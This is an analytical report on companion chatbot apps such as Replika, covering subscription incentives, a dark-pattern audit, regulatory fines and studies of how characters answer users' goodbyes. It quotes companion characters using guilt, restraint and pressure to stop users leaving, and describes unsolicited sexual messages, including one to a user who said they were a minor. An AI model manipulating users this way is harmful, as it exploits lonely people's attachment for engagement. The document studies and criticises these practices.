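# Selling emotional attachment: when AI firms sell the remedy for loneliness and dependence

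## The argument that a paid remedy can prolong the need it serves

A companion app, such as Replika, Nomi or Character.AI, is a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend, partner or confidant, and with which the user has an ongoing relationship. The user picks or designs a character, often with a face and a voice, and talks to it. The software stores details of the user's life and uses them in later conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025.

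A therapy app is also a chatbot product, but its maker offers it to reduce distress or treat a mental health problem such as depression. General-purpose assistants like ChatGPT serve many tasks, but some people still grow fond of them. Borges and Gill (2026) recount in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, thousands of users mourned its personality more than its abilities.

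Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to someone or something and is distressed by separation. Dependence is continued use that a person finds hard to reduce and that either crowds out other good things in their life or no longer brings the benefit they wanted. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening but still sees his friends as often as before may be attached without being dependent. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking fulfilling relationships. Someone who lives with family can feel it, and not everyone who lives alone does.

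Few US adults use companion apps regularly. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 US adults, found that 8% called themselves frequent users and another 27% had tried such an app once or several times. Revenue is also modest, but it is growing fast. Ma's *State of AI Apps 2026* (2026), an analysis for the market-data firm Sensor Tower, reports that companion apps took in $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for early 2023. Revenue is growing faster than the number of users, so the average user is paying more.

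### The steps of the argument

Critics of this trade argue that it can pay best when the remedy fails. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have an unmet need for closeness.
2. A firm sells them a substitute for it.
3. The firm's revenue depends on their continuing to use the substitute.
4. Design follows revenue, so the firm keeps the features that hold users.
5. The substitute displaces the friends, partners or treatment that would have met the need.
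6. The need persists or grows, and the user goes on paying.

The continuing payments then reward the firm for the design that produced them, which makes the sequence a loop.

The link between revenue and continued use is the easiest part of the argument to establish. Moore (2026) reports in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that essentially all consumer AI revenue has come from subscriptions or usage charges, with almost nothing from advertising. A firm that charges a monthly subscription loses revenue when a user cancels but earns nothing extra when she chats for longer, whereas usage charges rise with the time she spends.

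Design can follow revenue without anyone at the firm wishing users ill. Suppose a team tests two versions of a character, one that suggests ringing a friend and one that asks another question, and keeps whichever version has more users still paying after ninety days. After a few dozen such tests, the product will have drifted towards whatever retains people, including people who would do better to leave. Some users suspect something similar. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey, covers Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, including people who chat for amusement. It found that 27% said their bot at times wants to keep them talking. Their impression could reflect a retention strategy or ordinary chatbot politeness.

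The argument depends on whether the remedy displaces other parts of the user's life. A grocer profits from hunger that returns every day, and nobody objects, because bread feeds people and eating it does not make them worse at finding the next meal. If a companion app relieved loneliness each evening and left the rest of the user's life unchanged, its seller would be in much the same position.

Surveys so far give the critics only mixed support. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 72% of chatbot users said the tools neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, 15% said they hurt and 13% said they helped. Most of those respondents use chatbots for other things, but even in the Elon sample only 6% said their bot at times discourages them from talking with other people, and 59% would rather talk with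 friends and family, against 11% who prefer the AI. The public is more pessimistic about other people's use. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help those who turn to them for social and mental health support.

Self-reports could miss a slow loss of friends, and comparisons between users and non-users cannot by themselves show whether AI companions make people lonelier. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that those who used AI as a companion, a third of the sample, were lonelier than the rest. Gault (2026) notes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that the researchers could not determine whether loneliness had led young people to the AI, whether the AI had affected their social lives, or whether something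 else explained both. Only studies that follow people over time, and preferably assign them to use a chatbot or not, can settle that.

The argument has a weak version and a recursive version, which critics sometimes conflate. The weak version holds only that the seller has no financial reason to cure the need. This is true of many trades, including opticians, and by itself justifies watchfulness more than blame. The recursive version adds that AI products helped cause the need that an AI product now relieves. Gallup's young respondents suggest how this might happen. Six in ten often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, mostly on services whose algorithms choose what comes next. If those feeds had first helped cause the loneliness by displacing time with other people, a companion app would be relief sold by the industry that contributed to the problem.

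The recursive version of the argument is a more serious moral charge and needs more proof. A critic has to show that the earlier product did harm, which the Gallup survey cannot establish, and identify whose product it was. A firm that profits from a harm it helped cause arguably has a duty to repair it without charge. A different firm that later sells a remedy has no such duty, even if both firms build on the same technology. The recursion can also involve only one product and one seller, if the companion itself makes the user lonelier and so creates more demand for itself.

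### Muldoon and Parke on cruel companionship

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) develop this argument into a theory. They start from "cruel optimism," the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for the pursuit of something that promises happiness but stands in its way. Berlant's examples were upward mobility, reciprocal love and the American dream. People hold on to such hopes because the hopes help them through hard times, but this keeps them from adapting to what is really available. Muldoon and Parke argue that chatbot users likewise seek connection and become attached to a simulation of it, and that this attachment gets in the way of real connection. Their account adds a seller to Berlant's, since a company collects a monthly fee for the chatbot.

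Muldoon and Parke call the seller's position the "engagement-wellbeing paradox". Users come for relief from loneliness, while competition pushes developers to maximise engagement, meaning the time users spend, the messages they send and how often they return. A developer can therefore profit from prolonging the problem it offers to solve. This is a conflict of interest rather than a paradox, and Muldoon and Parke grant that it is partial. A service that people value benefits both sides up to a point, but their interests conflict when deeper attachment and longer retention harm the user's wellbeing.

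A paid AI character is supposed to prolong the need it serves through three mechanisms. The first is emotional investment. The character affirms whatever the user discloses, the user begins to rely on it to steady a bad mood, and leaving gets harder as it comes to seem a trusted friend. The second is unequal power, because only the user can be hurt, while the developer can rewrite the character's personality or add new charges without asking. The third is displacement, in which the character's easy company replaces more demanding human company and the user loses practice at the skills that human relationships require.

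Unequal power is a fair complaint, but it would apply just as well to a free app or to one that cured loneliness. Emotional investment explains why users stay. Only displacement explains why they remain lonely, and the article offers the least support for it. The article presents no data of its own, and cites documented cases in Muldoon's book *Love Machines* of users who turn away from other people as they use the app more. Such cases can show that this happens, but not how often.

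Muldoon and Parke also argue that no current chatbot could meet the need, however kindly its maker behaved. A chatbot doesn't understand the user's life and has no body or needs of its own, so the user never gets to look after anyone. One of the Elon respondents made the same point unprompted: "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." This is a good point about friendship, but it applies less clearly to relief, which may be what a distressed person wants. About half of the Elon sample agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset.

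Another part of the article is hard to reconcile with the rest. Muldoon and Parke treat loneliness as socially produced and describe a "care vacuum" left by shrinking public investment in mental health services and community life, which companies are eager to fill. But the less care and company people have, the less an app can displace. Someone with no friends nearby and no hope of seeing a therapist gives up little by talking to Replika. Their best reply is that when people treat loneliness as something to fix by private purchase, society faces less pressure to rebuild shared services. That may well be true, but it is a different claim from saying that the app keeps this particular user lonely.

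Muldoon and Parke limit their theory in three ways. They write that the dynamics do not affect every user, and that the risk arises when vulnerable people come to depend on the app. They discuss only adults. They also exclude general-purpose assistants, on the ground that the financial incentives behind them are markedly different. This last exclusion is a serious limitation because much of the emotional use happens on those assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. In the Elon sample, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, although the pollsters recruited people through their use of general assistants, which skews the comparison toward them. An assistant's maker also loses money when a subscriber cancels, but that subscriber may be staying for other uses, such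 as help with spreadsheets.

Muldoon and Parke repeat a consultancy's estimate that the companion market will reach $140.754 billion by 2030, but this figure deserves little trust. At the pace of early 2026, the mobile apps earn about $600 million a year, so their revenue would have to grow more than 230-fold in four years to reach it. The consultants may be counting web sales and many other products, but these are unlikely to account for such a large gap. The article's argument doesn't depend on the estimate, since companies in a small market can have a bad incentive too.

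### The incentive in numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows how large the conflict of interest could be. If an app costs $20 a month and loses 5% of its paying users each month (its churn rate), then of 100 subscribers, 95 pay in the second month, about 90 in the third, and so on. The average subscriber therefore stays for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 months and pays $400.

Now suppose the maker improves the app so that more users recover, find company and cancel, and churn rises to 10%. The average stay drops to 10 months, and the average user pays $200, half as much as before. If the firm also spends $50 on advertising to win each subscriber, its income per subscriber after that expense falls from $350 to $150.

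Referrals could close the gap. If every two users bring in one new paying customer on average, and the newcomers recruit at the same rate, one original subscriber is worth $200 + $100 + $50 and so on, or $400 in total. That is a high referral rate, perhaps especially for a product that people may not like to admit they needed. Payment by outcome would also work. If an insurer paid the firm more than $200 for every recovery, the cured user would become the more valuable customer.

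A flat fee can also reverse the incentive if chats are expensive to run. Suppose the fee is $20 a month, and computing costs $15 a month for a dependent user and $3 for a lighter user who is recovering. After computing costs, the firm makes $100 from the dependent user over 20 months, but $170 from the lighter user over 10 months. Cheaper computing reduces this advantage, and charging for extra messages removes it. Advertising would encourage firms to prolong dependence, because its revenue depends on users' attention. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment manager Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use through subscriptions, and that advertising on the social media model could raise this fivefold.

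The calculation leaves out users who cancel because the app is no good. An app that loses 12% of its users a month because it disappoints them earns about $167 from each, less than the one that cures them. The incentive therefore favours an app that soothes people well enough to keep them, without helping them to leave, over one that is useless.

### Four questions for each case

Some people think attachment should not be for sale at all, and they will object however a company makes its money. For everyone else, whether the argument applies to a particular company depends on four factual questions.

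1. Who had a part in the need? The recursive version applies only if an AI product helped to cause the loneliness, distress or dependence, and it applies with most force if the same firm made that product.
2. Does revenue rise as the need continues? The answer lies in how the firm charges and what each chat costs.
3. Does the design obstruct leaving? The evidence to look for is dark patterns, which Rauh and colleagues define as interfaces that alter users' choices or the flow of information to benefit the designer at the expense of users' welfare, whether or not anyone intended it.
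4. Did dependence grow? Heavy use is not enough to show this, and neither is affection. The user must find it hard to cut down, and must be losing other goods or no longer getting the relief that the app once gave.

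## Replika: a companion sold by subscription and altered by its maker

Replika was one of the first major companion apps. Eugenia Kuyda founded it in 2017, and *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports that she hoped it would give lonely users a supportive friend who would always be there. Her San Francisco company, Luka, has marketed the app on that promise. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo et al., 2024) quotes the slogan "The AI companion who cares". In June 2026 the slogan was "Always on your side", according to *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026), and the app's website carried a customer's account of how her Replika, Bud, had taught her to accept love again.

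De Freitas and colleagues describe typical Replika users as people who have few friends offline, live in small towns, do not fit in, or are going through something like a death in the family. Those troubles mostly began outside AI products, so they lend little support to the recursive version of the critics' argument. Luka counts more than 42 million registered users, while De Freitas and colleagues put active users at 2.5 million in 2024. The figures come from different years, but the gap suggests that most people who try Replika do not stay.

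In January 2025, three advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that Luka aims its advertising at vulnerable people. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) is a summary by one of the groups. They allege that the ads promise relief from loneliness and relationship difficulties without clinical evidence, misstate scientific research, and attach real people's social media handles to testimonials from invented users. They also say that several ads target teenagers, although Luka reserves the app for adults. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, also describes the app being offered as a way to reduce anxiety, learn coping skills and find love, with a character that users could set up as a therapist.

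### Romance as the paid tier

Replika is free to start, but Luka charges for additional features. De Freitas and colleagues list prices of $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for lifetime access. Payment let users choose whether their character was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, make voice calls and, until February 2023, engage in erotic role-play. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their character.

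The annual plan cost less than four monthly payments, so people who committed early paid less. The lifetime plan, which cost as much as 15 monthly payments, changes Luka's incentive. Once a user has bought it, her further chats cost Luka money, and the firm gains from her continued loneliness only if she buys the extras it sells, which include changes to the character's appearance and personality.

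Basic conversation was free when De Freitas and colleagues wrote, but Luka has since limited it. *Replika AI Companion*, a third-party listing checked against Luka's own pages on 3 December 2026, lists a free plan of about 100 messages, a Plus plan at $79.99 a year and a Max plan at $89.99. Plus removes the message limit and adds "full memory", so Luka now charges for a feature that makes a character hard to replace once it remembers years of someone's life.

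The groups behind the FTC complaint also allege, according to Chow, that Replika's characters send blurred "romantic" images, and that users who click on them get an offer to upgrade. They say other upgrade messages arrive during emotionally or sexually charged parts of a conversation. If so, this is a dark pattern, because it presents a sales pitch as a lover's gesture when the user is less likely to think about money. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

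### The removal of February 2023

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order telling Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It cited risks to minors and replies unsuitable for vulnerable people. De Freitas and colleagues report that Luka responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play worldwide. Characters that had reciprocated sexual messages the day before now answered "let's change the subject". *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that users had no warning.

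The Italian order cannot fully explain the removal, because it applied only in Italy, where Luka had promptly blocked the app, and required no change for subscribers elsewhere. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) instead attributes the removal to users' outrage at unwanted sexual advances. Both the order and the outrage may have contributed, and Luka may also have expected other regulators to follow Italy.

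Users on Reddit described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original characters, with erotic role-play restored. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". New customers did not get erotic role-play. Luka confirmed this arrangement a week later in a letter to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, and in June it proposed a paid version for Italy with romantic but not sexual content. It argued that requiring a payment card would serve as an extra age check.

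*Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (Sofia, 2026) reports that Replika now says it has also limited explicit romantic content and added warnings about emotional dependence. Comments on user forums suggest that people still fall in love with their characters.

### How users reacted to a changed companion

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies of how attached users were and what happened when a companion changed. In the first, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction. They rated Replika above a close friend on all three and below a close family member. The researchers write in their summary that users feel closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the survey asked about a close friend, which is a less demanding comparison. The respondents were also unusual in feeling about as close to apps and brands as to human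 colleagues and acquaintances.

For the second study, Kuyda helped the researchers recruit 120 users through Replika's official forums. Each user imagined that various things had ceased to exist and rated how much they would mourn them on a scale up to 100. Replika scored 64, a favourite brand 47 and a pet 75. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, so Replika stood out for how much they would mourn it rather than how disappointed they would be.

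The third study examined the real event, using 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The researchers found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update. Software sorted the posts by emotion, and two of the researchers read 100 that it had labelled sad to check its labels. Of these, 65 did express sadness, and 40 tied it to the total loss of the user's Replika.

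Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. *Alignment Is Not Enough* presents this fivefold rise in share as causal evidence, but De Freitas and colleagues state that the forum study cannot establish causation. Posts mentioning refunds rose much more, from 3 to 321. Many users were grieving, and many had also lost something they had paid for.

The last two studies were experiments with 320 and 302 users of various companion apps. The researchers randomly assigned each user an update to imagine, and the users rated how much they would mourn the original character.

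| Imagined update | Average mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| Character turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| Character turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Character understands language better | 21 |
| Character talks to thousands of users and loves hundreds of them | 40 |

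An option to restore the old character reduced the expected grief, but most of it remained. In the second experiment, participants agreed that the character who loved hundreds of people was technically more capable, but they still expected to mourn. They wanted to keep their standing with the character. Most people in the first experiment had no subscription and thought of their companion as a friend, so these reactions are not limited to paying romantic users. They are forecasts, however, and people are not very good at predicting their own grief.

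Mourning is good evidence of attachment, but not of dependence. Earlier forum posts are stronger evidence of dependence. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021, which found patterns of emotional dependence resembling those in dysfunctional human relationships. Users felt that Replika had needs and emotions they had to attend to, although Muldoon and Parke complain that a chatbot gives its user nobody to look after. This sense of duty to the character could make it harder to cancel the subscription.

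Luka's partial retreat also complicates the story about incentives, because in this case revenue pushed the firm towards what its customers said they wanted. It had removed a feature that people paid for, they demanded refunds, and it restored the feature for them within two months. The five studies provide no evidence on whether getting their partners back was good for these customers.

### Unwanted sexual messages

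Other users had the opposite complaint. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined about 800 Google Play reviews that complained of unsolicited sexual content from Replika. Of these, 317 gave too little detail to classify and 23 concerned role-play. One of the role-play reviewers described a character that kept sexualising the scene after the user had mentioned being a minor.

Some reviewers thought the software had picked up the behaviour from other users. This is possible. Luka told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it refined its language model with snippets of conversations and with users' reactions to messages, which ranged from "love" to "offensive". A model refined this way could learn to make advances from users who welcomed them, but it could equally learn to stop if enough users marked them as offensive.

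Reviews cannot show how often this happened, because most users never write one. But 800 complaints are too many to dismiss as a rare accident, and they make it harder to believe the promise of a companion who cares. They are also relevant to the allegation about blurred images, since a user would find it hard to tell an uninvited sexual message from an advertisement for a paid romantic tier. The reviews do not establish that Luka intended this.

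### The evidence in Replika's favour

The best-known evidence for Replika comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used it. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) found that these students were lonelier than typical students but still perceived high social support. Many used the app as a friend, a therapist and an intellectual mirror, often all at once. About 30 of them, or 3%, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. A Stanford University seed grant funded the study, according to *Author Correction* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024).

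The survey shows that some users credit Replika with a great benefit, but it cannot show how many of the 30 would have been all right without the app. Its respondents had chosen to use Replika and then to answer questions about it, so the survey probably missed students who had given up the app because it bored or upset them. It also cannot explain why the students were lonely.

Critics should still take this result seriously, because if the app really did stop a handful of those students from harming themselves, that would outweigh a great many wasted subscriptions. The students' high social support is also some evidence against the claim that companions displace people, unless the students were counting Replika as support. The survey does not show whether students whom Replika helped through a crisis recovered and stopped using it, or were still relying on it years later.

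Kuyda argues that companions can be built to promote human flourishing. Responding to criticism that Replika's characters had said harmful things, she told the *Washington Post* in 2024 that no developer can account for everything people say in a chat, and that better technology had brought great progress. Her claim about flourishing is technically plausible. A firm could ask users every month how often they see friends and how they are sleeping, and keep the features that improve the answers. But if a feature improves the answers and also leads more people to cancel, the firm must accept less revenue to keep it.

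Subscribers cannot hold Luka to that choice. Kuyda's intentions also do not bind whoever runs Replika after her, and she has other projects. In October 2026 she opened a group-chat assistant at another company, Wabi, according to EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats*.

### The Italian fine and the American complaint

Garante privacy fined Luka €5 million in a decision dated 10 April 2025. Its press release that May, *AI*, gives three main grounds. When the regulator stepped in on 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it had no means of checking users' ages although it claimed to exclude minors.

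The age checks that Luka added later were still weak when the regulator tested them. A user could sign up with a false date of birth and then correct it in the profile without losing access. Someone who failed the check could get in by opening a private browser window and entering a new email address, even a non-existent one. These failings are serious in an app that offers romance, but they concern data protection and children, and the regulator made no finding that Replika keeps adults lonely.

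Luka appealed. The regulator notes on both its decision and its press release that the appeal is pending, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December 2026. A related case may help Luka. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that in March 2026 a Rome court annulled the same regulator's €15 million fine against OpenAI. The court held that authority had passed to Ireland's regulator when that regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the firm's European base, before Italy reached its decision. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Luka told the Italian regulator in May 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands. If the court hearing Luka's appeal accepts this and treats the cases alike, it could annul the fine without ruling on whether Luka broke the law.

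The American complaint has made less progress. It is a request for the FTC to investigate Luka for deceptive and unfair trade practices, which the commission has no obligation to do. In August 2026, Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, still listed it as a 67-page complaint and not as a case the FTC had brought. Mills counts it among events that establish "concrete legal liability" for companion apps, but an accusation does not establish liability.

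The complaint alleges invented testimonials and misquoted research, which are familiar forms of false advertising that the FTC could act on without any theory of attachment. It also alleges that human-like design induces unhealthy dependence, a more novel charge to which the commission is less receptive. Chow points out that Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair in 2025, had written the year before that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was discussing targeted advertising, but the reasoning would extend easily to chatbots.

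### What the subscriber buys

A Replika subscriber pays for access to a character for a month, a year or life, but Luka, the company that makes Replika, can still change the character's personality. In February 2023, even lifetime subscribers found that Luka could change how their character treated them overnight. Luka then decided which users would get the old personality back. A dog breeder, by contrast, cannot make a dog cold towards its owner a year after selling it.

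De Freitas and colleagues suggest that companies keep earlier versions available so that users can go back. This would give subscribers some of the security they lack, but the researchers found in an experiment that it removes only part of the grief. The company could still withdraw those versions or charge for them.

A complete freeze on changes would also do harm. Luka took away people's partners by changing the app, but it would also have to change the app to add warnings about dependence or stop a character from making advances to a teenager. Subscribers need protection from harmful changes, and at present Luka alone decides which changes they get.

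## How companion apps charge for closeness and respond to goodbyes

Replika's competitors use many of the same sales methods, and some go further. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues audited five of the most widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script for each app on a phone reset to factory settings. The first round covered signing up and creating a character, and the second covered what a user can do before paying. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency and then a subscription, tried the paid features, and followed the steps for cancelling. The researcher also returned to each app after 4 and 25 hours away, noted any notifications and sent a message.

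The team then marked every dark pattern in the recordings, with at least two people examining each app, and found 276. Some hid, delayed or misstated information the user needed. Others skewed the choices on the screen, and the rest, such as pop-up advertisements, did neither.

| App | Poor or misleading information | Skewed choices | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
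| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |

The audit shows that all five apps use dark patterns, and that most of these serve to sell something or bring the user back. Its totals are a poor way to rank the apps, because an app with more screens has more places to find a dark pattern, and a tiny "X" beside a large "subscribe" button counts for as much as a slot machine. The annotators also disagreed about 12% of the "other" group, including whether a character's thanks for a purchase was manipulative or just polite.

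### Paying to get closer

Replika, Linky and Paradot assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Paradot awards "relationship points" towards the next level. Companion apps often claim to let shy people practise ordinary social life. Rauh and colleagues object that a points system contradicts this claim, which is hard to dispute, since people do not earn points to unlock affection from their friends.

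All five apps also have their own currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money a purchase costs. The currency often leaves users with a small balance they can spend only by coming back. Depending on the app, users can spend it on clothes and furniture for the character, or on more and better AI-generated images. In Paradot, white skin tones cost more than any others. Linky has slot-machine games and lets users spend currency on random draws of cards, some rarer than others.

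Users can earn in-app currency as well as buy it. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some the first time they open the app each day, and Linky and Paradot give more for turning on notifications. Linky gives its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users see the prices each time they collect it.

Selling in-app currency lets a firm that charges a flat monthly fee earn more from the people who use the app most. Three of these apps therefore combine a subscription with purchases that have no monthly limit and rewards for daily visits, a business model closer to that of a mobile game than a magazine.

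The apps also use the character to sell. Replika's subscription screens show the user's companion in the background, and the character expresses pleasure when the user buys it things. In Paradot, one annotator learned that the character was forming memories, clicked to see them, and got an offer to upgrade instead.

### Staying away and cancelling

Every app in the audit prompted absent users to return, through rewards, notifications or messages in which the character worried about them. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and did not make clear which came from AI characters and which from other people. To turn the notifications off, users had to change at least four settings on two screens.

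Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five apps, all except Nomi, gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe. They do not describe each cancellation step, so the audit is better evidence of confusing instructions than of a long or obstructive procedure.

They also told each character they would unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika and Linky responded with questions about why the user would want to leave. HiWaifu's reply was mildly reproachful but ended with the character walking away. Paradot generated a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are single replies, and another attempt might have produced different ones.

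To see whether customers had noticed the same designs, the team collected 13,984 Google Play reviews from April 2025 to April 2026. For each app and type of behaviour, software selected the 20 reviews closest in wording to a short description, and the researchers counted how many were about that behaviour. They searched for dark patterns only among the 4,432 reviews that gave three stars or fewer. On average, about 6 of the 20 reviews described misleading information or skewed choices, while nearly 14 described crashes, poor images and other performance problems. Because the team checked only the closest matches, these figures don't measure how many users were unhappy. Human-like behaviour came up more often in praise than in complaints, which complicates the case for banning it outright.

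### What happens when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a larger test of how apps respond when a user signs off. The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and a wellness app called Flourish, running 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user and exchanged four messages with a character. The researchers' program then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the reply.

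They identified six tactics:

- **Premature exit:** the character suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect:** it implies that leaving will hurt it.
- **Pressure to respond:** it asks questions that demand an answer.
- **Fear of missing out:** it hints at something the user will miss.
- **Restraint:** it describes physically holding the user back, or implies that the user needs permission to go.
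- **Ignoring the goodbye:** it carries on as if the user had not sent one.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish's replies had none. Across the five apps that used the tactics, the share was 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies).

In the abstract of the same paper, De Freitas and colleagues instead give the share as 43% of 1,200 farewells across all six apps. But in their published counts, adding Flourish lowers the share to 31%. Leaving out both Flourish and Chai does give 43%, so the abstract may contain a figure from an earlier calculation. The 37.4% figure is the one to use.

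Some of these replies are mild. The most common tactic, premature exit, appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies and includes lines a friend might say at the end of a party, such as "You're leaving already?" But even without those replies, the five apps answered roughly a quarter of farewells with another tactic.

In chat records, only 12% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, contained a farewell. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, so the people who talk to the character most are also the most exposed to its replies to goodbyes.

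### Whether the tactics work, and what they cost

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers built to resemble a commercial companion. Each participant sent a farewell, got one of six replies at random, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

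| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which led to 3.60 further messages on average. The researchers' headline claim that manipulation raises engagement by up to 14 times comes from this result, and the multiple is so large because people send almost nothing after a plain goodbye. The gain in time was less than a minute and a half.

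That line also has an advantage over the others because it is unfinished. Someone who answers "Sure, what is it?" is showing the courtesy most people would show a neighbour. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the line worked just as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it does not depend on an established relationship.

Participants' ratings linked the extra messages to curiosity when the character hinted at something more, and to anger under all five tactics, but not to enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their reply. Some offered to come back later, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab their arm.

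The tactics that angered people most, which were restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond, also made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. Premature exit and fear of missing out did not significantly raise either intention. Customers' reactions may therefore discourage firms from using the crudest tactics, but they give firms no reason to drop the most effective one. But participants were reacting to a stranger's chat with an invented product, and someone who has talked to the same character for a year might be much more forgiving.

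An extra minute of use is worth most to an app that shows advertisements or charges for messages. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising when De Freitas and colleagues tested them. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation, as critics would expect, but Chai had a lower rate than Replika and Character.AI, which had no advertising. With so few apps, how an app charges does not reliably predict how it responds to a goodbye.

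Flourish's clean record shows that a chatbot can be friendly and still let people leave, but not that a profit-seeking company can afford this. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, and at the time it had no advertisements or paid extras. Chai, a commercial app with advertising, is better evidence that a profit-seeking company can afford it, because more than 86% of Chai's replies to farewells used none of the six tactics.

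### A character that seems to need care

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) suggests why needy messages might keep people from leaving. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort when distressed, from the caregiving system, which leads them to comfort others who seem distressed. A companion that is always available and never judges appeals to the attachment system. If its messages also express loneliness or fear of abandonment, they appeal to the caregiving system. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to need them.

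The standard explanation for how a companion chatbot displaces other people, as De Freitas describes it, is that it satisfies the user's need for company or spares them the unpredictability of other people. On the caregiving account, a chatbot could also displace friends by being demanding, if the user gives it attention that a sister or neighbour would otherwise have had. De Freitas thinks older people who have lost family members or pets may be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look after.

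Pets also keep their owners attached by needing them, and few people object. But a dog really needs to be fed, and no company can make it needier to increase sales.

Under this proposed account, a needy goodbye should work better on users who are more attached, and feelings of responsibility and guilt should help explain why some users see less of other people. The farewell experiments do not yet support it. "I exist solely for you" kept people for less time than any of the other manipulative replies, and guilt explained none of the effect. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, which is barely long enough to feel responsible for her. A proper test would need people who have used the same companion for months.

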